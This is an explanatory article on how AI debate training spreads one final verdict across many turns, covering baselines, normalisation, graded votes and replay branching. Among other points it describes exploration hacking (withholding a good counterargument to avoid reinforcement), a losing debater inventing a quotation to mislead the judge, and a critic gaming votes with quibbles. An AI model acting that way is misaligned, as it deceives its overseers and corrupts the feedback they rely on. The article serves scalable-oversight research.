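# Credit assignment in AI debate: how one final verdict trains many turns

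## How is an AI debater trained, and why does the verdict come last?

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that the supervisor could not answer alone. Two AI models argue about a question, a human or a weaker AI model reads the argument and names a winner, and training makes the models more likely to argue in ways that win. The method is part of scalable oversight, the area of AI safety research that looks for ways to give accurate feedback to systems whose work people cannot easily check. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018).

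In the basic form of AI debate, the judge decides once, at the end. A debate may have four turns or twenty, and that single verdict is the training signal for all of them. Working out how much each turn contributed to the result is called credit assignment, a problem that long predates AI debate.

### The debate game

Both debaters see a question, and each states an answer, which may be the same as the other's. They then alternate short statements, called turns, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won, which is the verdict. The game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one debater gains the other loses, so each does best by maximizing its own chance of winning.

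Nobody tells either debater which side to take. Irving and colleagues suggest telling the judge something like "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." After training, a user can ask the model for its answer without running a debate.

The method rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, a debater that lies gives its opponent an easy way to win, so honesty is the best strategy. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as an empirical one that may hold in some settings and fail in others. Whether it holds depends a good deal on the judge.

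Refutation makes a weak judge useful, because someone who would never find the flaw in a long argument can often recognise it once an opponent points it out. But the opponent's objection may also be flawed, which is one reason to delay the verdict. In the 2018 paper's example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice takes the lead by pointing out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, until Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who ruled as soon as they felt confident would have ruled without knowing about the passport. The debate should therefore run until neither side expects another statement to change the judge's mind.

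There is a formal version of the argument. Let H be a fast procedure that stands in for the judge, q the question, x Alice's statement and y Bob's reply. In a debate of two turns, Alice can force a win exactly when

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

that is, when some statement of hers survives every possible reply. Adding turns adds alternating quantifiers. With a judge that can only check answers directly, the reachable questions are those in the class NP, whose solutions have short proofs. With debates whose length may grow polynomially with the question, they are those in PSPACE, a class that is believed to be much larger and that contains everything a computer can settle with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

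This result depends on the phrase "every possible reply", because the theorem assumes that Bob finds the fatal objection whenever one exists. A trained Bob writes a handful of replies and learns from how they fared, and the theorem doesn't establish whether he ever gets good at finding that objection. The experiment in the 2018 paper doesn't settle this either, because its debaters learned nothing and chose their moves by brute search, with 10,000 simulated continuations per move. The judge was an image classifier that identified handwritten digits from six visible pixels, with 59.4% accuracy when the pixels were random. When an honest and a lying debater declared their digits in advance and then took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. That is decent evidence that truth has an advantage under strong play in this small game, but it doesn't show whether training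 produces strong play. Theorists have worked on this gap since, and *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that learning should be central to any study of scalable oversight.

### Learning from wins and losses

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and reward. In the standard vocabulary (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023, *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*), an agent takes actions, receives rewards, and looks for a policy, a rule of behaviour, that earns as much reward as possible. For a language model, the policy is the model itself and the actions are the text it writes. The model samples its text, so the same prompt yields different texts on different occasions, and training relies on this variation.

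A common method, described in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), scores a group of outputs for the same question and uses the average score as the baseline. An output's advantage is its score minus that baseline (DeepSeek also divides by the spread of the scores). A policy-gradient update then makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose Bob writes four critiques of the same opening statement, and one wins while three lose. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores 0, the baseline is 0.25, so the winning critique has an advantage of 0.75 and each losing critique has an advantage of −0.25. The update uses these advantages but gives the model no explanation of why the one critique won.

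Debaters usually learn by self-play, in which one model argues both sides. This keeps the sides evenly matched, which matters because a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob cannot refute. It also provides a curriculum, since each side's opponent improves as fast as it does.

Board games provide an encouraging precedent for training on a final result. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) trained a single network, AlphaZero, to play both sides of a game. The rules scored the final position as −1, 0 or +1, so no one had to judge individual moves. Within 24 hours, the program played chess, shogi and Go at a superhuman level. Irving and colleagues regard AlphaZero as a debate model in which the rules of Go act as the judge. They observe that an amateur can count the score of a finished game between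 two masters without knowing which moves were mistakes. Similarly, a weak judge is most likely to be right when judging a debate as a whole, after it ends.

The comparison makes debate look somewhat better than it is. AlphaZero had more to learn from than the final result. Its network also learned to forecast the outcome from every position, and before each move AlphaZero searched through simulated continuations, which gave the network a better-informed choice to imitate. The DeepSeek recipe drops the separate forecasting model to save computation and uses the group average instead. A judge can also be wrong about who won a debate, whereas the rules of Go always give the correct winner. In the post accompanying *AI safety via debate* (2018), OpenAI's researchers conceded that self-play had worked well in practice for games but came with no theoretical guarantee.

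Training on debates with current models looks much like the 2018 sketch. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class as both Alice, who solves a mathematics problem, and Bob, who criticises her solution. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed frozen during training. It voted eight times on each finished debate, and each debater's reward was their share of the votes. If six votes went to Alice, she received 0.75 and Bob 0.25. In a longer variant, Alice also wrote a rebuttal, which received the same reward as her solution.

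A reward like this one, computed only from the verdict, is a final reward. A turn reward is given for a single turn, either before the verdict or in addition to it. Kenton and colleagues penalised critiques and rebuttals that ran too long, and any turn with faulty formatting, but none of their rewards measured the quality of the argument in a particular turn.

### The primes below 100

A small example shows what goes missing. The question is how many prime numbers lie below 100, and the right answer is 25.

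In turn 1 Alice answers 26 and lists her primes, wrongly including 91. The mistake is easy to miss because 91 is odd, does not end in 5, and has digits that add up to 10, so the quick tests rule out 2, 3 and 5 as factors. In turn 2 Bob criticises her answer, perhaps by pointing out that 91 = 7 × 13, or by complaining that she gave no method or that her list is hard to read. In turn 3 Alice replies, and in turn 4 Bob closes.

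A judge who would have missed that 91 isn't prime can still check that it equals 7 times 13. Irving and colleagues make the same point with the example of counting primes in a range far too large to list. Alice gives a false count, and Bob repeatedly says which half of the range contains the error, until they disagree about a single number that the judge can test.

Now suppose Bob names the factors in turn 2. Alice insists in turn 3 that she checked her list carefully, Bob uses turn 4 to thank the judge and repeat that Alice is wrong, and the judge rules for Bob. Turn 2 should earn the credit because it contains the decisive refutation, a statement that exposes a real flaw in the opponent's case and without which the verdict would probably have gone the other way. On Alice's side, turn 1 should get the blame because that is where she included 91 in the list. By turn 3, her only good option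 was to admit the error.

The training algorithm receives only a 1 for Bob and a 0 for Alice, which doesn't show why Bob won. It would have received the same numbers if Bob had wasted turn 2 on the layout of the list and found the factors only in turn 4, or if he had never found them and the judge had disliked Alice's tone.

The simplest method is to give the same credit to everything the winner wrote. *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models (Zhang, 2026), calls this a crude approximation that works for shorter outputs. It works less well as the sequence gets longer. In an AI agent's long task, one wrong step at turn 3 gets the same penalty as the dozens of correct steps that follow it. In Bob's case, training would make him more likely to thank the judge as well as to factorise 91.

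Pignatelli and colleagues define credit assignment as learning how much an action influences an outcome "from a finite amount of experience". They trace the problem to Marvin Minsky, who remarked in 1961 that every success in a long task involves a vast number of internal decisions. Over enough debates, accidental associations would tend to cancel, because Bob would thank the judge in debates he won and in debates he lost, while the factorisation would keep appearing on the winning side. But each sample requires a complete debate and its judging, so a finite number of debates may not be enough for the accidents to cancel.

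### Three ways to fail at refutation

Suppose Bob still does not mention 7 × 13 after a long training run. Bad credit assignment is one possible explanation, but there are two others that better credit assignment would not fix.

Bob may never have tried the refutation, and reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the model has already sampled. If all of Bob's critiques miss the factors and lose, they get the same reward. *RePO* (2025) notes that the advantage in group-average methods is then zero, so there is nothing to learn from. If a few critiques win with some other argument, training strengthens that argument instead. Bob would usually miss the refutation because it is hard to find. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) describe a more troubling reason in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which outlines how a developer might argue that a debate-trained system is safe.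 Their argument needs training to reach nearly optimal play, and they warn of exploration hacking, in which a model avoids a high-reward strategy so that training will not reinforce it. They give the example of withholding a good counterargument, and say that nobody yet knows how to rule out exploration hacking.

The judge may also ignore Bob when he names the factors. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairings of a strong debater with a weaker AI judge on programming and logic puzzles, without any training. Adding a critic made the judge more accurate in three pairings and made no difference in two. In those two, the judges checked the proposed answer much less often once a critic had spoken, and summarised the critic's disagreement when they should have verified it. Those critics were also no better than the judges at telling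 right answers from wrong ones, so the judges might have gained little even by paying attention. People may be better listeners than weak AI judges, going by the title of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026).

Kenton and colleagues ran a side experiment that comes close to isolating this failure. They froze Alice and trained only Bob, using the true answers. Bob learned to classify her solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but he improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the frozen judge to reach the correct verdict. He had just one turn in these debates, so the credit could not have gone to another of his turns. The researchers suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy or too hard to change, but they did not determine the cause.

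Credit assignment could fix the remaining failure, in which training doesn't separate Bob's useful turns from the rest. Sometimes Bob names the factors, the judge listens, and Bob wins, but training rewards his closing pleasantries as much as his arithmetic. Other times he names the factors in turn 2 but loses the debate by saying something foolish in turn 4, and training makes the factorisation less likely along with the foolish remark.

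In the primes debate, the three possible causes of Bob's failure are fairly easy to tell apart. We can read a few hundred of his second turns to see whether 7 × 13 ever appears. If it doesn't, we can write it in by hand and see whether the verdict changes. It is fair to blame the way training shares out the reward for Bob not finding the factors more often only if he sometimes finds them and the judge usually rules for him when he does.

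## What does one verdict teach each turn of the debate?

Suppose Bob sometimes finds the refutation and it usually persuades the judge. He names the factors of 91 in one debate out of ten, and wins 90% of those debates. In the other nine he tries something else, such as complaining about the layout of Alice's list, and still wins 40% of the time. His average reward is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.45. Against that baseline, naming the factors has an average advantage of +0.45 and everything else has an average advantage of −0.05.

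So the verdict trains Bob in the right direction. How fast he learns depends on how large that signal is compared with the luck in each debate, and the luck is considerable.

### The policy gradient with a final reward

A policy gradient is an estimate of how to adjust a model's weights so that its average reward rises. For Bob's side of one debate it is

g = Σₜ (R − b) ∇ log π(yₜ | sₜ).

The sum runs over Bob's turns, where sₜ is the debate so far, yₜ is Bob's text in turn t, and π(yₜ | sₜ) is the probability the model gives that text. The term ∇ log π(yₜ | sₜ) is the change in the weights that would make the text more likely. R is the reward from the verdict and b is the baseline. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains language models on two-player games with an update of this form. One model plays both seats, and the result for each seat scales the update for everything the model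 wrote in that seat.

The factor R − b is the same for every turn. If Bob wins, turn 2 and turn 4 both get +0.55, and if he loses they both get −0.45. It may look as though this must reward his closing pleasantries forever, but on average it doesn't. Suppose that nothing Bob could write in turn 4 would change his chance of winning. Then his expected advantage at that point is some constant c, whatever he writes, and the expected contribution of the turn is

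c Σ_y π(y | s) ∇ log π(y | s) = c ∇ Σ_y π(y | s) = c ∇ 1 = 0.

The probabilities of all the texts Bob might write add up to 1, so they can't all rise together. If his closing makes no difference to the verdict, the pushes on different closings cancel on average, and the turn gets zero expected credit. For the same reason, subtracting any baseline that doesn't depend on what Bob writes in the turn leaves the average update unchanged.

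When a turn does matter, averaging leaves the difference between the expected reward after Bob's text and the average reward from that position. Credit assignment is supposed to find this difference, so a final reward gives every turn the right credit when averaged over enough debates.

### Idle turns add noise

We can work out how many debates are enough by assuming that one adjustable number in the model controls how readily Bob names the factors and another controls whether he thanks the judge in turn 4. He thanks the judge half the time, which doesn't affect the verdict. In a real model these habits share billions of weights, but separating them makes the arithmetic clearer. The average update to the first number is 0.1 × 0.9 × (0.9 − 0.4) = 0.045, in units set by the learning rate, and the average update to the second is zero.

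In a batch of eight debates, the random part of the push has a standard deviation of about 0.055 for naming the factors and 0.088 for thanking the judge. In a typical batch, chance therefore moves Bob's thanks about twice as far as the refutation moves for actually helping him win. Bob becomes more or less polite depending on whether he happened to be polite in the debates he won or in those he lost.

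Luck matters less over many batches because the accidents partly cancel. If the probabilities stayed where they started, 100 batches would move the refutation by 4.5 and the thanks by about 0.9 up or down. But that takes 800 debates on one question, and a training run usually visits a question only a few times. Bob therefore has to learn the general habit of looking for real errors from a few noisy examples on each of many questions.

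Longer debates make this worse. With these numbers, the useful turn contributes about 0.024 to the variance of the update from a single debate, and each idle turn contributes about 0.062. If Bob has two turns, one useful and one idle, the total is 0.086. With ten turns, nine of them idle, it is 0.58, nearly seven times as much. The signal is the same in both cases, so it takes nearly seven times as many debates to measure it equally well.

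Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017) show in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* that when no single action correlates much with the final reward, the variance of the policy gradient is roughly the variance of the reward multiplied by the variance of ∇ log π for the whole sequence. ∇ log π is a sum of T uncorrelated terms, one per step, so its variance grows almost linearly with T. Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, All Roles*, describe the same difficulty in training a model on conversations, where passing one final reward back through every earlier turn gives high-variance advantages as the number of turns increases.

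Idle turns also occur outside the example. When Elasky and colleagues tested debates without training the debaters, most of the benefit came from the critic's opening stance, and rebuttals neither improved nor worsened the verdict. If the same is true during training, rebuttals should get almost no credit, yet under a final reward they add as much noise as any other turn. Rebuttals may still matter in a few debates, but those debates have to supply enough signal to outweigh the noise from the rest.

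Discounting is a common way to shorten the effective sequence. It gives an action less credit the longer before the reward it came. Salimans and colleagues point out that this works when actions have short-lived effects but biases the gradient when their effects last. A refutation's effect typically lasts until the verdict. Discounting would therefore give Bob's factorisation in turn 2 less credit than his thanks in turn 4, although the factorisation deserves more. Liu and colleagues use a discount factor of 1, which means no discounting.

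### What eight debates reinforce

The chance that none of eight debates contains the factorisation is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. If none does, Bob can still expect to win about three of the eight. Training then strengthens whatever he wrote in those three, perhaps a complaint about the layout or a confident tone, and weakens whatever he wrote in the other five. Over the long run, 80% of Bob's wins contain no refutation (0.36 out of 0.45).

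A batch in which every attempt fails does not change the model. In *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026), training raised a model's success rate from 60% to 100% on one three-colour passcode, but the rate stayed at zero on another, which never appeared in groups of 256 samples. Bob wins 40% of the time without the refutation, so batches that lack it still change the model, but he learns mostly from irrelevant details.

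There is an exact formula for how often this happens. Let μ be the probability of success, τ the probability of success by a particular rare route, and N the number of samples. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, show that the chance of a group that updates the model but contains no success by the rare route is

(1 − τ)ᴺ − (μ − τ)ᴺ − (1 − μ)ᴺ.

For Bob, μ is 0.45 and τ, the chance that he names the factors and wins, is 0.09. With eight debates, the formula gives 46%. This is slightly more than 43% because it includes batches in which he names the factors and loses, where training makes the refutation less likely.

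Larger groups don't help at first. The figure rises from 40% for groups of two debates to 58% for four, then falls to 22% for sixteen and 5% for thirty-two. In very small groups, all the debates often have the same result, so they produce no update. Large groups usually include a winning refutation. Mid-sized groups, the size most people can run, produce many updates from incomplete evidence.

Training doesn't act directly on a refutation that Bob didn't try, but probabilities have to add up to 1, so that refutation can become less likely as common winning critiques become more likely. In a simplified model with a fixed list of possible answers, Plyusov and colleagues prove that the total probability of correct answers can rise while the probability of the correct answers missing from the sample falls. They found signs of the same narrowing in real language models. When they trained on groups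 of eight sampled answers and gave less weight to groups that were mostly correct, a 7-billion-parameter model's chance of solving a mathematics problem at least once in 256 attempts rose from 64.1% to 70.3%.

In mathematics the narrowing is tolerable because the solutions that survive are still correct. In debate, Bob got many of his common wins without finding any error. If he forgets the rare critique that does find one, he is left with the bad critiques.

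### Comparing each role with its own average

Subtracting a good baseline from the reward removes some of this noise. Without one, a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss would strengthen everything Bob wrote in every debate he won and never directly weaken anything. For his closing thanks, subtracting 0.45 cuts the variance by nearly half, from 0.1125 to 0.062 per debate. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) explains that this is standard variance reduction, which leaves the estimate unbiased.

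In practice nobody knows that Bob's true average is 0.45, so a trainer estimates it from a group of debates on the same question. This estimate includes the reward of the debate being compared with it, but *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that the effect is trivial. In a group of eight, subtracting the average of all eight rewards gives exactly seven eighths of the result of subtracting the average of the other seven, and adjusting the learning rate can make up for the difference.

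It matters more whose rewards go into the average. Alice's and Bob's rewards in any debate add up to 1, so an average over both is always 0.5, however hard the question is and whoever is stronger. It therefore contains no information about how well either debater should have done. Suppose Alice wins 90% of debates. With a baseline of 0.5, nine out of ten of her debates strengthen everything she wrote, including her mistakes, and nine out of ten of Bob's weaken everything he wrote. These effects still cancel on average, but the variance of her reward around the baseline is 0.25, compared with 0.09 around her own average of 0.9. Giving each role its own average fixes this. Some debate researchers run eight debates per question, then subtract the average proposer reward from each proposer's reward and the average critic reward from each critic's.

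Liu and colleagues provide the most striking evidence that this matters. They trained language models on noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game, with a reward R of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. For each type of game and each seat, they kept a running average of rewards, b, which they updated after every match as b ← 0.95b + 0.05R. They used R − b as the advantage for all of the player's turns in that match, a method they call role-conditioned advantage estimation.

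Under the plain policy gradient, which has no baseline, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing within 100 to 200 updates, and the model began to output bare moves. Its accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 35% to 12%, and its score on general reasoning benchmarks fell from 44% to 40%. With role baselines, the reasoning stayed at around 1,300 to 1,500 characters and the general reasoning score rose from 40% to 47%. The size of the gradient varied erratically and then fell to nearly zero under the plain version, but stayed steady at about 0.1 with role baselines.

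Liu and colleagues did not test a shared average, but their plain version was equivalent to using one. Their games are zero-sum, so the average over both seats is always zero, and subtracting it changes nothing. The comparison is therefore evidence about separate baselines, and not only about having a baseline at all. The role averages differ from the shared one only when one seat does better than the other, as the first player does in noughts and crosses. It is surprising that such a modest correction prevents such a dramatic collapse, and one comparison on small games is limited evidence for other settings. Still, a debate in which one side proposes and the other criticises is probably more lopsided than noughts and crosses, so there is more to correct.

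Results from teams of cooperating models suggest that the size of the benefit depends on the set-up. Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. MAS*, trained three agents to search for information, check it and write an answer, with one shared reward for the outcome. They show that normalising every role by the same mean μ and standard deviation σ multiplies the squared size of a role's gradient by roughly

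(σₖ² + (μₖ − μ)²) / σ²,

where μₖ and σₖ are the role's own mean and standard deviation. A role whose typical reward is far from the shared mean gets oversized updates. When three separate 7-billion-parameter models filled the roles, the team learned to stop using its search agent, and its average accuracy was 28.0%. Separate statistics for each role raised this to 43.8%. When one model played all three roles, the gain was only about one percentage point. Debate training usually uses one model for both sides, so the smaller figure may be the better guide, although cooperation and competition could easily differ here.

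The group must also consist of separate debates. Jiang and colleagues argue that comparing participants within one conversation is ill-defined, because they influence one another and decide the outcome together. Comparing two debaters this way would also be pointless, since the winner would always be above average and the loser below.

Even a role's own average is a rough standard for judging a particular turn. In eight debates about the primes, Alice may give the wrong answer, 26, in five and the correct answer, 25, in three. Bob has almost no chance of winning those three, because there is no error to find, but the group average also includes his critiques of the wrong answer. A sensible critique of a correct solution then gets a negative advantage. Sampling several replies to the same opening would make the comparison fairer.

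### Dividing by the spread

DeepSeek's method, and many others based on it, goes on to divide each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. This changes what the model learns to maximise. If k out of G debates are wins, the standard deviation is σ = √(k(G − k)) / G. Bay and Yearick prove that the update from the group is then exactly

σ × (average direction of the wins − average direction of the losses),

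where a "direction" is the change in the weights that would make an output more likely. Without the division, the multiplier is σ².

σ is 0.5 for eight debates that split evenly and 0.33 for seven wins and one loss. Without dividing by σ, the even group counts 2.3 times as much as the lopsided one (0.25 against 0.11). Dividing by σ reduces that ratio to 1.5.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, goes further and says the formula has its strongest effect on prompts that are almost decided. This is true of individual outputs, since the single loss in the 7–1 group gets an advantage of −2.65, while a loss in an even group gets −1. But an even split still produces a larger total update across the group, although the division narrows the gap.

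With large groups, the model maximises 2 arcsin √p instead of its win rate p. On that scale, a gain of one percentage point counts 2.3 times as much at a win rate of 5% as at 50%. This may be desirable in ordinary mathematics training, since it puts more effort into the hardest problems. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* also notes that dividing by the spread has repeatedly stabilised training in practice.

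Dividing by the spread carries a risk in debate that it doesn't carry in mathematics. On many of the questions where Bob wins 5% of the time, Alice is right, so his rare wins come from the judge's mistakes. Dividing by the spread gives those wins extra weight in his training. The only protection is that Alice also trains on those debates and has an incentive to stop him.

### Win-or-loss verdicts and graded ones

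A verdict can carry more than one bit of information. The judge may state how confident it is, or a trainer may collect several votes on the same finished debate and reward each debater according to its share of them, as Kenton and colleagues do with eight votes.

How much extra votes help Bob depends on where his luck comes from. Suppose it all comes from the judge, who would vote for him in 90% of rereadings of a debate with the factorisation and 40% of rereadings of one without it. Then eight votes cut the variance of his reward from 0.25 to 0.05. If the judge would instead give the same vote every time, and Bob's luck comes from what else he wrote and how Alice replied, eight votes don't reduce the variance at all. Extra votes also don't remove a bias that all the votes share, such as a preference for long critiques.

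The votes also don't show which turn won the debate. With infinitely many votes from the noisy judge, Bob would get exactly 0.9 whenever he named the factors and 0.4 whenever he didn't. His closing turn would still get +0.45 when he named them and −0.05 when he didn't, regardless of what it contained. In a batch of eight, the random push on his thanks would fall from 0.088 to about 0.027, but not to zero.

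Dividing by the spread also causes a problem when rewards are graded. Suppose Bob gets all eight votes in seven debates and seven of the eight votes in the eighth. He has lost only one vote in 64, quite possibly through a slip by the judge. But after the division, the eighth debate has an advantage of −2.65, the same as if he had lost it outright.

Irving and colleagues suggest a majority vote among several judges, which is less noisy than a single vote but still gives only a win or a loss. When the factorisation wins Bob most of the votes, using a majority makes its effect clearer. If seven judges vote independently, the factorisation raises his chance of winning the majority from 29% to 99.7%, compared with 40% to 90% for a single vote. But when a debater is far behind, a majority hides substantial progress. A critique that raises Bob's share of the votes from 5% to 20% raises his chance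 of winning a majority of seven from almost zero to only about 3%. Averaging the votes would reward him for that progress.

Giving partial credit for a minority of the votes can also reinforce poor tactics. The critic that Kenton and colleagues trained learned to quibble over ambiguities in the wording of problems, which occasionally won some of the votes but rarely a majority. Under a majority rule, this tactic would have earned very little reward.

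The choice of payoff also affects how a losing debater behaves. Irving and colleagues compare debate with Go, where a player who is behind will start a large, risky fight. The fight lowers the player's expected score but raises the chance of winning, which is all that counts. In a debate with a win-or-loss verdict, a debater who is behind has the same reason to gamble. It may search for a subtle argument that might prove important, which would be useful, or it may try to mislead the judge.

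For example, suppose an honest closing statement would leave the judge 30% confident in Bob. He could also invent a quotation from Alice. There is a 20% chance that the judge believes it and becomes 80% confident in him, and an 80% chance that the judge notices and becomes 5% confident. If the judge names whichever side seems more likely to be right, Bob always loses by being honest and wins one time in five with the invention. If his reward is the judge's confidence, he gets 0.30 for honesty and an average of 0.20 for the invention. Irving and colleagues propose this second kind of reward. The judge gives Alice any score between −1 and 1, and Bob gets the negative of it, so a debater no longer benefits from a move that increases the variance of their score but lowers its average.

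They acknowledge that a graded score requires more of the judge, and that it isn't clear how to get such scores from people. A noisy judge may supply them by accident. If a judge who is 30% confident in Bob names him the winner 30% of the time, Bob's average reward is the same as under a graded score, although any single verdict is still a win or a loss. The noise smooths out the sharp threshold at 50% that creates the incentive to gamble.

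However, a graded score doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of gamble. Bob might instead make a true but difficult argument that the judge has a 20% chance of following and an 80% chance of dismissing as a desperate quibble. The numbers are the same as for the invented quotation, so Bob would learn to leave that argument out too.

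## Can replaying a debate from one turn show what that turn was worth?

Two debates on the same question can differ in every turn, so a difference in their verdicts is weak evidence about any one turn. A replay allows a cleaner comparison because it changes one turn and keeps everything before it. In the primes debate, we can stop after turn 1, when Alice has answered 26 and listed 91 as a prime. Bob then writes several versions of turn 2, the debaters play each version to the end, and the judge rules on each. If Bob wins more often with the versions that give the factors of 91, Alice's opening can't be the reason, because it was the same every time.

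A replay estimates the action value of a turn,

Q(s, y) = E[R | s, y],

which is the average final reward when the debate so far is s, the debater writes y, and the current models write all the later turns. The value of the position, V(s), is the average of Q over everything the debater might write there, and the turn's advantage is Q(s, y) − V(s). For Bob's turn 2, Q is 0.9 if he gives the factors and 0.4 if he doesn't. A final reward teaches the same advantages on average, so the point of replaying is to measure them with less noise.

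Each replay still ends in a single win or loss, so some noise remains. If Bob plays out one debate with the factors and one without, the result is better with the factors 54% of the time, the same 42% of the time, and worse 4% of the time. With about five replays of each version, the gap of 0.5 is roughly twice its typical error.

Replays are possible because a debate is text, so a language model can reread turn 1 and continue from there. In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) say this works only if the record contains everything that affects what happens next. If a debater kept private notes between turns, a replay would have to restore them too. Zhang adds that feeding a text back into a model may not exactly reproduce the state the model was in when it wrote the text, and recommends repeating identical branches to see how much the results vary when nothing has been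 changed.

### Branching at every turn

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) used replays to train debaters. Each question was about a short story that the debaters could read, but the judge could see only the passages they quoted. One debater defended the correct answer and the other defended the most tempting wrong one. Both wrote an opening speech without seeing the other's, then read both openings and wrote their second speeches at the same time.

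The debaters were copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, which had first learned to imitate debates by people and by GPT-4. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, further trained on human judgements, partly so that its stated confidence would match how often it was right.

In what the researchers call branching rollouts, they chose one debater in each debate as the target. The target wrote two openings and its opponent wrote one, which produced two versions of the debate. In each version, the target then wrote two second speeches and the opponent wrote one, which produced four finished debates in total. The judge scored each one by its confidence in the target's answer.

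Suppose the judge's confidence is 0.8 and 0.6 in the two debates that begin with opening A, and 0.5 and 0.3 in the two that begin with opening B. Each opening's score is the average over its two debates, so A gets 0.7 and B gets 0.4. Each second speech appears in only one debate and takes that debate's score. The three preference pairs are A over B and, after each opening, the better second speech over the worse one. Training favours the speech that scored 0.5, even though it scored less than both speeches after A, because it is compared only with the other speech that followed the same, weaker opening.

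The researchers trained on these pairs with a modified form of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that makes a model more likely to write the better of two texts. Standard DPO uses only the information about which text is better. Their version also uses the size of the difference. If the two speeches have scores r₀ and r₁, the target probability of preferring y₀ is

P = σ(γ(r₀ − r₁)),

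where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and γ is a constant, which they set to 7 for debate. The model's own preference is

P_θ = σ(β[log(π(y₀|s)/π_ref(y₀|s)) − log(π(y₁|s)/π_ref(y₁|s))]),

where π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this training and β, here 0.5, controls how strongly the method holds the model close to that copy. The main part of the loss is the cross-entropy between P and P_θ, which is smallest when the two match. A small extra term directly encourages the better speech.

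With γ = 7, the gap between 0.7 and 0.4 gives a target of 89%, while a gap of 0.05 gives 59%. Standard DPO would aim for 100% in both cases, so it would learn as much from a small chance difference in the judge's confidence as from a clear improvement. The method also needs no separate baseline, because both speeches follow the same history and V(s) cancels out of the difference.

The researchers also tried using the logarithm of the judge's confidence C, or its logit, log(C/(1 − C)), as the reward. With plain confidence, a rise from 10% to 20% counts the same as a rise from 70% to 80%. The logarithm gives the first rise about five times as much weight as the second, and the logit about one and a half times as much. After one round of training, the logarithm and logit models beat the standard DPO model in 67% and 71% of debates respectively, so the size of the judge's preference was clearly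 useful. But they won only 41% and 42% of debates against the model trained on plain confidence, the simplest of the three rewards.

The full training used two rounds, each adding 7,512 preference pairs from 1,252 questions. It raised the debater's estimated win rate against the other saved versions of itself from 31% to 67%. Judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points on 433 test questions, although nothing in the reward depended on the correct answer. This mattered because earlier attempts to train debaters had not clearly made judges more accurate. Arnesen and colleagues compared different reward formulas but never trained a debater without the branches, so the improvement isn't evidence for branching in particular.

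### Second speeches that hardly helped the judge

The same study casts doubt on whether the debaters won by refuting each other. Arnesen and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which a model argues for an assigned answer without an opponent. Judges who read one consultant were right 68% of the time. In double consultancy, judges read a consultant for each answer side by side, but neither consultant had seen the other's case. Those judges were right 75% of the time, compared with 77% for debate. So most of debate's advantage over a single consultant came from showing the judge both cases, which requires no refutation.

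Even the last two points may not have come from refutation. The researchers also trained debaters to give just one speech each, so neither could answer the other. Judges were as accurate on these debates as on the longer ones. In this format a debate looks exactly like a double consultancy, yet in the second half of training the debate-trained models nearly always led to more accurate judgements than the consultancy-trained ones. Training against an opponent seems to have improved the opening arguments. For example, by the end of training, the debaters in the main experiment quoted 96% more words from the story.

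A replay measures how much a whole speech moved the judge, which complicates the idea of giving credit to a "refutation turn". Two of every three preference pairs compared second speeches, the only speeches that could contain a rebuttal. But a second speech could also include new quotations or sound more confident, so it could get credit for an extra quotation even if its rebuttal had no effect.

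Accuracy might also have been equal because the second speeches pushed as many verdicts towards the wrong answer as towards the right one. Replays would then find real differences between second speeches, and training would reinforce the persuasive ones without making the judge any better informed.

Alternatively, refutations may have had almost no effect on the judge. Arnesen and colleagues couldn't tell whether their debaters failed to refute each other properly or the judge failed to use good refutations. If the judge was the problem, the correct credit for a refutation was close to zero, and more replays would only have measured that small value more precisely. Rebuttals did no better on Elasky and colleagues' code and logic puzzles, so the result doesn't seem limited to short stories.

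### One random turn at a time

Branching at every turn quickly requires a lot of compute. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind branch only once per debate, a procedure they call prefix-then-diverge. For each question, the training program picks one turn uniformly at random. The current model writes a single version of every turn before it. At the chosen turn, the model writes several independent versions, and each continues to the end with one sample of every later turn. The judge then votes on each finished debate. Only the text of the chosen turn contributes to the gradient, and the rest of the debate serves as context.

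In a debate with only Alice's solution and Bob's critique, roughly half the batch trains Alice and half trains Bob. If there is also a rebuttal, the program chooses each of the three turns a third of the time. Google DeepMind hasn't published the algorithm that turns the rewards into updates, but with an ordinary policy gradient and a group baseline, the average update would point in the same direction as with plain final rewards.

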